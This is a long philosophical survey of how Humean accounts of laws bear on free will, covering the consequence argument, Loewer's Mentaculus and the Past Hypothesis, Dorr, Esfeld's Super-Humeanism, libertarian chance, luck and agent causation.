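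Albert accepts that whether Atlantis existed might depend on whether somebody snaps her fingers, because her decision picks out one exact state and with it one past. He denies that this gives her control over the past, since she cannot know which decision goes with which past. But Mathias Frisch described a case to which this answer does not apply. A pianist is playing a familiar piece in which one part comes twice, with a different ending each time. She isn't sure whether she is playing the part for the first or second time, and decides to play the second ending. She knows from experience that such decisions are usually right, so this one is good evidence that she has already played the first ending. If there are few other records of what she has played, then on Albert's account the notes she has already played depend on her decision, and she can know this.

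Albert's best answer is that the dependence is too fragile to use. If somebody offers the pianist a million dollars to make it true that she has already played the first ending, and she plays the second ending to get the money, this will not work, because her decision would then be evidence only that she wanted the money.

Loew argues in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that if such answers succeed, the Past Hypothesis does not help explain why we cannot control the past. Without the hypothesis, far more of the past would depend on our decisions. Even the existence of Rome, of which there are countless records, might depend on whether I snap my fingers. But I still could not know whether Rome existed if I snap them or if I don't, so my ignorance would also prevent me from controlling whether it existed.

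Loew also thinks that Albert cannot explain why the pianist's case is so fragile. Albert needs the Past Hypothesis to make records reliable, so that the evidence of my trip to Paris would still have been evidence if I had decided differently. But then it is unclear why the pianist's decision should stop being evidence as soon as her reasons are slightly different. The fragility is easy to explain if we do not hold the Past Hypothesis fixed, because almost any small difference in the present would then have led back to a radically different past, as a different *b* does in Ruth's case. A past event that depends on my decision would not have depended on it if my reasons, or anything else, had been slightly different, so our influence on the past would be very extensive but useless.

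This is a serious objection to Albert's explanation of why we lack control, but it does not show that Loewer can drop the Past Hypothesis from his reply to the consequence argument. Without it, a compatibilist who keeps the laws fixed has to say that if Ruth had lowered her hand, Rome might never have existed. Few people who accept that the exact past would have been different will accept that. With the Past Hypothesis, Loewer can say that the past would have looked the same.

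Other critics think that Loewer and Albert's answers miss the main problem. In *Compatibilism and Control over the Past*, Swenson argues that control over the past poses a serious challenge for compatibilists in general. Michael Moore accepts that people control the past in some possible cases and tries to keep such cases rare, but Swenson thinks he fails. Loewer's knowledge requirement gives Loewer a principled way to keep them rare. But it defines control as something a person can use, and an incompatibilist may care more about whether the past left her any alternative than about whether she could exploit it.

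### Is the Mentaculus the best system?

Albert and Loewer call the Mentaculus "arguably a complete scientific theory of the universe". Hemmo and Shenker, in *Is the Mentaculus the Best System of Our World?*, doubt that it deserves this standing. Loewer concedes that much remains to be done before anyone can be confident that every objective probability, from coin tosses to natural selection, comes from the Mentaculus. He also allows that the right probability distribution may differ from the one he uses, or that there may be no single right distribution.

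These doubts weaken his reply to van Inwagen less than they weaken the theory as a whole. The reply requires that people's brains can reach different decisions from the same coarse state, and that lawful histories leading to these decisions have pasts that look like ours. It doesn't require the Mentaculus to cover natural selection. Loew's objection is more relevant because it removes one reason for treating the Past Hypothesis as a law, though Loew notes that Albert has other reasons, such as the hypothesis's role in explaining why entropy increases.

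A different worry comes from theories that *Strong Determinism* calls strongly deterministic, whose laws allow only one history even without any information about how things are at some moment. The rule that a cell is dark if and only if its number is a multiple of three fixed the row of twenty cells in this way. If the laws of our world were like that, the actual past would be the only lawful one. Anything that made a difference to the past would also make a difference to the laws, so Loewer could not reject PAST and keep LAWS.

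One cannot make every world strongly deterministic by adding a law that lists the position and momentum of each particle at some moment. For *N* particles, such a law would contain 6*N* exact numbers, which is too complicated for the best system to include. But *Strong Determinism* also describes a version of quantum theory, the Everettian Wentaculus, in which a simple law specifies the universe's starting state. (In Everettian theories, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in a different branch of reality.) According to the paper, this theory is empirically equivalent to the Mentaculus. Whether Loewer's defence of free will succeeds would then depend on something that no experiment could reveal. A Humean in a strongly deterministic world could still follow Beebee and Mele and let the laws vary, but Loewer would have to give up the claim that nobody has any influence over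 the laws.

### Does the reply need Humean laws?

Loewer needs the best system account to explain why a statement about the beginning of the universe, or a probability in a deterministic world, can be a law. His reply to the consequence argument assumes less, because the actual laws hold without exception in every history he considers. Believers in governing laws can accept that these laws would have governed a slightly different beginning. Believers in powers can accept that particles with the same powers might have started out in slightly different places, but they have reason to reject Lewis's divergence miracles.

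Non-Humeans can also keep the laws fixed while varying other things. Demarest observes that we do much of our counterfactual reasoning this way. Non-Humeans may dispute the Past Hypothesis, but they can hardly object to asking what would have happened under the same laws.

So almost any compatibilist can give Loewer's reply, and a Humean who gives it does not use the claim that laws depend on what people do. She also avoids the problem of radical freedom, because the alternatives she considers obey the actual laws, so no one in them travels faster than light or jumps over Manchester Town Hall.

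### Dorr's case against miracles

Dorr reaches a similar conclusion about the past without using statistical mechanics. He starts from the puzzle raised by Anna's match, but his example is someone who did not blink at a certain moment. *Past* is the premise that if she had blinked, some initial stretch of history would still have been exactly the same. *Laws* is the premise that the actual laws would also have been the same. *Closure* is the premise that whatever necessarily follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. Together with determinism, these premises imply that if she had blinked, she would not have blinked. Dorr thinks this is plainly unacceptable, because we have no trouble saying how many dominoes in a certain arrangement would ring a bell if they fell, even if their world is deterministic.

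Closure has some odd consequences. If I were a poached egg, something impossible would be true, and on a strong version of Closure everything would then be true, including that I was a normal human being. But Dorr points out that the argument needs Closure only for finitely many claims and for suppositions that could have been true, and somebody could certainly have blinked. That leaves Past and Laws as the premises to question, and Dorr rejects Past.

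When we say that if John had forgotten his breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months, we take his earlier breakfasts for granted. Such judgements may seem to support Past. Dorr agrees that a good theory has to fit them, but he thinks they require only that the past would have been *approximately* the same, since whether John ate breakfast last Tuesday does not depend on the exact position of every electron.

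Lewis had considered this option, but he found it hard to imagine how two deterministic worlds anything like ours could stay only slightly different for long, because little differences keep giving rise to big ones. Dorr answers that our best deterministic theories are continuous. This means that for any length of time and any limit on how far two histories may drift apart, every starting state close enough to the actual one leads to a history that stays within the limit throughout that time. If differences double every second, a history that starts out less than one part in 10^1084 away from ours can remain close to it for an hour. The laws allow a difference that small. Dorr's answer requires a finite past, because there has to be a starting state to adjust.

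Continuity does not guarantee that the person blinks in any of these histories. But if tiny differences grow quickly, as Lewis worried, some of them should eventually affect whether somebody blinks. Ruth's vote works this way. Dorr doesn't need to add the Past Hypothesis to exclude pasts like that of Elga's egg, because a universe that starts in almost exactly the same state as ours also starts with low entropy.

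Dorr holds that denying Laws has much worse consequences than Lewis realised. Denying Past is also hard to accept, because if determinism is true and the woman had blinked, no moment in the history of the universe would have been exactly as it was. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, thinks that neither denial is acceptable. He proposes a theory on which, if you had chosen differently, the laws would not have been violated and the initial conditions would have been the same. But by Dorr's argument, anyone who accepts both claims in a deterministic world has to restrict Closure, so that we cannot always infer what follows from two things that would have been true.

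### Esfeld's Super-Humeanism

Loewer and Dorr imagine that the particles were in slightly different places long ago. In *Why determinism in physics has no implications for free will*, Esfeld (2019) proposes that much of what physicists call the initial state was not there at the beginning. He bases this on Super-Humeanism, a version of Humean supervenience with a much smaller mosaic than Lewis's.

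Esfeld's mosaic contains only "matter points", the distances between them, and the changes in these distances. *N* points have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 distances between them. A point has no intrinsic qualities, and only its distances from the others distinguish it.

We cannot work out from the distances between points at one moment how those distances will change, so nobody could write down a simple law using distances alone. To state the laws, physicists therefore assign numbers such as mass and charge to the points and a wave function to the whole configuration. Esfeld regards all of these as part of the best summary of how the points move. He cites Molière's joke about a doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". If mass is whatever makes things accelerate in a certain way, he thinks, saying that they accelerate because they have mass is no better an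 explanation. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a single number for a body's mass accounts for its behaviour in many different situations. Esfeld would say that a good summary should do this, and that it gives no reason to add mass to the mosaic.

Super-Humeanism changes what counts as a fact about the past. It was already true in 1618 that the Thirty Years' War was beginning, but only because of what happened in the next thirty years. Esfeld thinks the same is true of the initial values of masses, fields and the wave function of the universe. Physicists calculate from an initial state that includes these values, but the values depend on how matter moves throughout history, including the motions of human bodies.

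Esfeld thinks that if quantum theory is true and somebody had chosen otherwise, the basic equations would have been the same but the universe would have had a slightly different initial wave function. He therefore considers it ambiguous to say that what happened before we were born is not up to us. This is true of how the matter points were arranged, but false of the initial wave function if our actions help to settle it. In the abstract of *Super-Humeanism and free will* (Esfeld 2019), he counts it as an advantage over standard Humeanism that he can reject van Inwagen's argument without making the laws depend on us.

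This strategy works only if events before the choice do not already fix quantities such as the masses or the wave function. In a Newtonian world with many bodies, the accelerations before noon would usually fix the masses. Changing the masses to fit an unexpected movement after noon would then spoil the fit with what happened earlier, so the law itself would have to change. Bohm's version of quantum theory leaves more open, because particles follow only one of the many courses that a wave function allows, and different wave functions could fit the same course up to noon. This is why Esfeld uses the wave function as his example. But he has to assume that a suitable wave function exists whenever someone might have chosen otherwise, and he does not prove this.

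A more basic objection is that Esfeld does not use "the past" in its usual sense. When van Inwagen says that nobody has any choice about what went on before we were born, he means what was already the case then. On Esfeld's view, that includes only the matter points and how their distances were changing. If H includes only these, H and the laws do not entail that Ruth raises her hand, so determinism in van Inwagen's sense is false and there is nothing to reconcile with freedom. If H also includes the wave function, H and the laws do entail that she raises it, but only because the wave function partly describes what she and everyone else will do.

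Esfeld can reply that this is the only determinism physics offers. Physicists calculate the future from an initial state that includes masses and wave functions, and on his view these are not facts about the past alone. This is a good reply for someone who already accepts Super-Humeanism. But anyone who thinks electrons had their charge before there were people, whatever people later did, will still think that the initial state was wholly in the past and that nobody has any choice about it.

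## Does a Humean world have room for libertarian choice?

Someone who thinks that all these replies fail, and that determinism does rule out free choice, can still believe in free choice by denying determinism, as libertarians do. Van Inwagen, a libertarian, imagines a thief who is about to rob a poor-box and decides not to. If the decision was undetermined, there is a possible world with the same laws as ours, and exactly the same history up to the moment of decision, in which he takes the money. Libertarians also think that the thief himself has to settle which of these happens. A Humean world can easily leave both courses open, but it is much harder to say what in such a world could count as the thief's settling the matter.

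### Leaving both courses open

The best system of a world can include laws that give only probabilities. Suppose that in all of history a thousand people face a choice like the thief's, and that 507 of them, including the thief, refrain, in no pattern. As with the thousand coin tosses, the best system may then give each person an independent one-half chance of refraining. If the thief had taken the money, 506 people would have refrained, and the same system would still have been the best. So two possible histories can have the same laws and the same past, even though the thief refrains in one and steals in the other.

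If all thousand people had stolen, the laws would have been different, just as they would have been if every coin toss had landed heads. But any one person could have chosen differently without changing the laws. So Loew and Hüttemann's argument that the laws are up to us if our actions are up to us doesn't work for chancy laws like these. A libertarian Humean doesn't need that argument, because the past and chancy laws together don't entail what anyone does.

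Whether our world has chancy laws is a question for physics. On the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, every particle has a tiny chance at each moment of undergoing a "collapse" that narrows its position, whereas Bohm's and Everett's versions of quantum theory are deterministic. In his 1996 paper "Freedom from Physics", Loewer argues that because Bohm's theory makes almost exactly the same predictions as the chancy versions, philosophers who rest freedom on quantum chance could never find out whether the freedom they seem to feel is real. Speleophysics' *Quantum Mechanics and Libertarian Free Will* quotes the passage.

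The best system account adds a difficulty for libertarians. Esfeld points out that a deterministic theory is more informative than a chancy one, so a chancy theory counts as the best system only if its greater simplicity makes up for the information it leaves out. A libertarian who infers from her own freedom that physics must be chancy can also seem to put armchair argument ahead of evidence, a worry Steward raises in *Libertarianism as a Naturalistic Position*.

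### What does chance add to control?

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell has argued that indeterministic laws make room for free will, according to Conscience and Consciousness' *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* (2020). But laws that allow two outcomes do not by themselves give an agent control over which one occurs. Dupré (1995) observes in *The Solution to the Problem of the Freedom of the Will* that it is not obvious how denying determinism makes freedom any less of a problem.

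Steward (2022), in *Laws Loosened*, explains how hard it is to get from chancy laws to control over our decisions. Chancy laws do not guarantee that determinism is false. Mendel's laws of inheritance give certain crosses a one in four chance of producing a particular combination of genes, yet deterministic processes might settle what each offspring inherits. To rule out determinism, the chances have to belong to the fundamental laws. Events at that level are tiny, and Ted Honderich suggested that they might make no difference to anything as large as a person, because each of the possible events would have had the same large-scale effect. If some of them do affect what a person decides, then either she controls them or her decision is a matter of luck. If she controls them, we need to know how, since nobody knowingly controls an electron in her brain.

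The libertarian Robert Kane gives the most detailed answer. Speleophysics explains it with the example of Ned, a student who is up late with a paper due the next day. He is very tired, but he wants an A, and putting the paper off will lower his mark by at least a grade. Kane suggests that networks of neurons may amplify quantum events, so that nothing determines in advance whether Ned sleeps or finishes the paper. The outcome is still not an accident, because he wants to do both and so has his own reason for whichever he does. By contrast, an archer who misses because of a nervous twitch has done something she had no wish to do.

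Kane has a good answer to the charge that an undetermined choice must be irrational or accidental. But Steward objects that Ned still seems to have no influence over *which* quantum event occurs and gets amplified. *Why there are no good arguments for determinism* goes further than Kane, arguing that the right kind of indeterminacy in a torn decision entails the right kind of non-randomness. Even so, chance gives Ned an alternative, while his control comes from acting on his own reasons, which he could also do in a deterministic world.

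### Loewer's regress

In "Freedom from Physics" Loewer argues that chance does not help the libertarian. He starts from the principle that, in a chancy world, one event can cause another only by altering its chance or the chance of an intermediate event. Suppose that pressing a button makes a machine emit an electron with a one-half chance of having spin up. Pressing the button is a cause of the detector's registering "up" because it raises the chance of that result from zero to a half.

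On this view, someone choosing at noon can influence which choice she makes only by influencing its chances beforehand. Earlier states of the world, together with the laws, fix those chances, so she has to influence the earlier states. But she can do that only by influencing their chances, which even earlier states fix, and so on back to a time before she was born. Loewer concludes that she cannot influence her choices at all.

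Speleophysics finds a gap in this argument. The state of the world before the agent's birth fixes only the chances that events had *then*, and these chances change as undetermined events occur. On Kane's view, the agent's own wishes make a choice probable when the time comes. She didn't choose to have these wishes at first, but they are hers, so when they raise the chance of an act, she raises it. Speleophysics admits that this reply has a "flavor of compatibilism". The admission is serious because a compatibilist says the same about wishes that determine an act. Anyone who finds the reply convincing needs a further reason to think that determinism takes our control away.

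A libertarian could also object that Loewer looks for control in the wrong place, because Ned controls his choice by making it, not by influencing it from some earlier position. To defend this, the libertarian has to say what making a choice consists in beyond the undetermined event of the choice occurring.

Humean chances depend on the whole mosaic, including what people choose, but this doesn't give the Humean another way out. One choice among very many makes practically no difference to the best system, as the thief's case shows, so this dependence gives a single agent no influence over the chances.

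Esfeld concludes from Loewer's paper that if our decisions cannot influence a deterministic law or the initial state of the universe, they cannot influence the probabilities in a chancy law either. Any conflict with freedom would therefore come from "the very fact of there being universal physical laws". Esfeld thinks there is no conflict with either kind of law, since the laws summarise how things move, including how we choose to move our bodies.

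The two cases are not quite parallel. Deterministic laws and the past entail that the thief refrains, but chancy laws and the past entail only that he has a one-half chance of refraining. Someone may have no choice about a chance and still have a choice about what happens. To rule this out, Esfeld needs something like Loewer's principle that a person can affect an outcome only by affecting its chance.

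Other libertarians hope that a mind outside the physical order could use quantum chance. Esfeld (2000), in *Is quantum indeterminism relevant to free will*, criticises a view on which intentions affect the brain without adding any force to those physics recognises. Liu (2006), in *How we can be free from physics*, thinks libertarians are unlikely to succeed unless agency contains elements outside the natural order. Liu offers a model in which free choices may violate the rule that gives quantum probabilities, though experimenters would be unlikely to notice, and believes this is probably the only model to which Loewer's argument does not apply. A Humean, however, would say that if choices departed from the rule often enough to matter, the rule would not exactly summarise what happens, and the true law would be whatever best described both particles and choosers.

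### The thief and the two Barneys

Van Inwagen imagines God returning the world, thousands of times, to its exact state just before the thief decides. The thief refrains about half the time and robs the box the rest. Nothing about him differs beforehand, so it begins to look like luck that he refrained. Beebee and Mele illustrate the worry by imagining a tiny roulette wheel in his head. He acts on his reasons for refraining if the ball lands on black, and on his reasons for stealing if it lands on red. He is not responsible for where the ball lands, so it is hard to see how he can deserve credit for refraining, beyond any he deserves for having those reasons. If he has them because of earlier choices that also depended on a wheel, the same problem arises for those choices. Changing the odds does not help, because he would not be responsible for where the ball lands even if nine slots in ten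 were black.

Some philosophers deny that the thief has any definite chance of refraining. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, argues that the replay argument depends on an unjustified claim about chances in the replays. Vicens (2015), in *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice*, finds no support for such chances in introspection or in the metaphysics of causation. Conti, in *Against an Argument for Objective Probabilities of Undetermined Choices*, rejects the argument that free choices must have chances because we are usually more motivated to take some options than others. Philip Goff thinks physics is evidence against this view. If somebody made a million duplicates of a person deciding whether to water a plant, and repeated the experiment many times, physics predicts that roughly the same proportion would water it each time. Goff thinks the proportion should be unpredictable if the choice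 were totally up to each duplicate.

A Humean need not worry about a stable proportion, because on her view the chance summarises what choosers do and does not constrain the duplicates to match it. She can also allow that a best system might not assign chances to some events. Steward describes a world where red things turn blue after ten seconds and then back again, and everything else is chaos. But removing the chances does not remove the luck objection, because the thief who refrains and the thief who steals are still alike in every respect until they choose.

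Beebee and Mele think that their own kind of compatibilist faces almost the same problem. In their example Barney, who lives in a deterministic world, steals his neighbour's cake. On their account he could have done otherwise because there is a possible world with exactly the same past in which he goes bowling instead. Up to that moment the two Barneys have the same abilities, character and thoughts, so nothing about Barney explains why one steals and the other bowls.

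Libertarians and Humean compatibilists face a complaint about *present* luck, which is luck at the time of decision. Most compatibilists don't have this problem, though they face a complaint about what Beebee and Mele call *remote* luck, our lack of control over conditions long before our birth. Whether a Humean has to answer the complaint about present luck depends on which alternatives she appeals to.

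| Who could have done otherwise | Same past in the alternative? | Same laws? | Earlier difference to explain the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Inwagen's thief | Yes | Yes | None |
| Barney | Yes | No | None |
| Lewis at his desk | Until just before the act | No | A few extra neurons fire |
| Ruth at her meeting | Only as far as anyone could notice | Yes | A hidden quantity has a different value |

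Loewer's account of cases like Ruth's avoids present luck altogether. Lewis's account avoids it when the divergence miracle comes before the decision, but not in Beebee's auction case, where the miracle might be the decision itself.

Beebee and Mele consider whether a Humean could explain the difference between the Barneys by the difference in their laws. Perhaps it is a law in one world, but not in the other, that anyone in Barney's state steals the cake. But it is a law in the one world partly *because* Barney steals, and it fails in the other because he doesn't. His decision would then help to explain the law that was supposed to explain it. They say that this "smacks of unacceptable bootstrapping", but leave open whether it really is unacceptable. Other people's past behaviour cannot explain the difference either, because the worlds share their past. If a thousand people in Barney's state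 had already stolen cakes, they did so in both worlds.

The Humean has a better reply. On her view there is also a possible world with exactly our past in which the next dropped stone hovers in the air. Nothing in that shared past explains why the stone falls in our world and hovers in the other, but nobody calls its falling luck. The thief's decision looks like luck because it can go either way under the laws of his *own* world. But if God replayed Barney's decision and the laws of Barney's world held in every replay, Barney would steal the cake every time.

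This makes Barney's position less like the thief's than Beebee and Mele suggest, but it raises a problem. The Humean holds the laws fixed to show that the theft was not luck, and lets them vary to show that Barney could have gone bowling. Hüttemann objected to a similar switch in the case of the two fathers. The Humean needs to explain why the two questions call for different tests. She might say that luck concerns how reliably an act follows from a person's reasons, while ability concerns what the past leaves open. But the slide showed that a person can lack the ability that matters for blame even when the past leaves the act open.

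### Does anyone act in a mosaic?

Some libertarians think that events alone, determined or not, can never amount to a person's doing something. Timothy O'Connor holds that the agent herself causes her intention to act, for a reason. On this view, known as agent causation, the cause of the intention is the person, a lasting thing, and not just an event inside her.

Groff (2016), in *Sublating the free will problematic*, uses a children's flipbook to explain what such philosophers find missing from the Humean picture. When a child flicks through the pages quickly, the figures seem to run and jump, but each drawing is still and none of them does anything. Groff thinks that the Humean world is like this throughout, and that the real world contains things that have powers and exercise them. Salt has the power to melt ice. People also have a power over their powers, to use them or hold them back.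 If the cause of a decision is simply the person who decides, Groff argues, there is no gap between her and the act where luck could enter. Groff agrees with Bird, however, that powers do not help with free will if they are, as Bird holds, properties that fix what follows what.

In *Laws Loosened*, Steward also argues that things with powers settle what happens. Steward compares laws of nature to a country's laws, which may require parents to register a birth within 42 days but do not say on which day. Even strict laws of nature may likewise limit what happens without dictating it. Steward holds that things settle what the laws leave open by acting, whereas many philosophers assume that it must be left to chance. On Steward's account, we have lost sight of this answer because a Humean metaphysics contains only powerless items, such as events and particular facts, and so has nothing but laws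 to move the world along. This diagnosis fits philosophers who reject powers but keep governing laws, but it does not fit Lewis, who thinks that nothing moves the world along. Steward accepts that laws that do not govern pose no evident threat to free will, so the complaint against the mosaic must be that it contains nobody who could be bound or free, rather than that it binds the thief.

A Humean can reply that people do bring things about in the mosaic, and that bringing something about is a pattern of dependence. The thief's decision caused his hand to stay in his pocket if, without the decision, the hand would have gone to the box. A person acts when what her body does depends in this way on what she decides, and what she decides depends on her reasons. The flipbook is misleading because it lacks this dependence. If somebody rubs out the kick on page ten, the ball still flies on page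 eleven, because the artist drew each page separately. In the Humean world, if there had been no kick, the ball would have stayed where it was. The regularities of the whole mosaic make this true, and a flipbook is too short to have such regularities.

Groff would answer that the Humean has only compared one flipbook with others, and that none of them contains any activity. The Humean can still distinguish raising an arm from having it jerked upwards, and a planned theft from a compulsive one, because the patterns of dependence differ. But her account leaves out the producing itself. Hume used the example of the palsied man to argue that we don't find any producing in our own case either. His argument shows at most that we don't perceive it, and someone who thinks that acting just is producing will not accept a pattern as a substitute.

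Even if agents do produce their decisions, that may not remove luck. When God replays the thief's decision, the same man, with the same powers and reasons, sometimes causes a refusal and sometimes a theft. On Groff's account he is the cause each time, but the account does not explain why he causes one rather than the other. Groff regards the motives behind a particular decision as irrelevant to the metaphysics of agency, but they matter to anyone who wants to praise the thief.

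### Turner's supervenience argument

Many libertarians prefer to avoid agent causation and rely on the chances found in physics. Turner (2009) argues in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Naturalism* that they cannot do this and also use the consequence argument. Turner defines naturalism as the view that all events and causal relations depend on what happens in fundamental physics. The argument concerns the first act anyone ever had a choice about. Suppose this act was a woman raising her hand, and that one undetermined event in her brain helped cause it.

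1. The causes of her act, the outcome of the undetermined event and the laws together entail that she raises her hand.
2. Nobody had a choice about these things, since they were all in place before anybody had a choice about anything.
3. So nobody had a choice about whether she raised her hand.

The last step uses Finch and Warfield's replacement for van Inwagen's rule beta. If there was no first act that somebody had a choice about, there was never any such act.

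The argument is harder to make if the undetermined event is part of her act, such as the movement of one particle in her hand, and not one of its causes. The past and the laws then leave her act open, and Turner has to show that she had no choice about the particle. Turner allows that people may have direct control over their decisions. If someone asks how you would have decided differently, you can properly say that you would just have done so. But if you claimed you could stop an electron from gaining a certain spin, and couldn't say how, you would be claiming a very mysterious power.

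Someone may object that the woman controls the particle by raising her hand, just as we move electrons in our nerves by wiggling our toes. Turner replies that this reverses the dependence. When an accident cuts somebody's spinal cord, his toes stop moving because the electrons no longer flow as they should. For a naturalist, the large event happens in virtue of the small ones, so a person controls the large one only if she controls some of the small ones.

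Turner's argument threatens Kane and others who rely on both physics and the consequence argument. Turner does not aim it at O'Connor, who rejects naturalism in this sense. Philosophers still try to combine libertarian freedom with a physicalist view of the mind, and Moore (2023) defends one such model, with some caveats.

Humean supervenience raises this problem if the qualities in the mosaic are physical, because the fact that you raise your hand is then nothing over and above many tiny facts and holds in virtue of them. Loew and Hüttemann used this connection to argue that if raising your hand is up to you, some facts about its particles are up to you. Turner uses it to argue that since no facts about the particles are up to you, raising your hand is not up to you either.

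Loew and Hüttemann's direction is the natural one for a Humean compatibilist. She can say that having a choice about the particles just means that they would have moved differently if the woman had decided differently, which requires no mysterious power. She can also reject the claim that the laws were in place before anybody acted, since Humean laws depend on the whole of history. Turner recognises that a Humean compatibilist can deny that nobody has a choice about the laws.

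A libertarian who relies on the consequence argument cannot use this last reply, because her argument that determinism rules out freedom requires the laws to be fixed. She also cannot easily say that control depends only on what would have happened if the agent had decided differently, since agents in a deterministic world may have plenty of that kind of control. A Humean libertarian therefore needs some other reason to think that determinism and freedom conflict, such as the idea that a free agent must be the ultimate source of what she does. It is hard to see how an agent could be an ultimate source if her every act is a pattern in the Humean mosaic.
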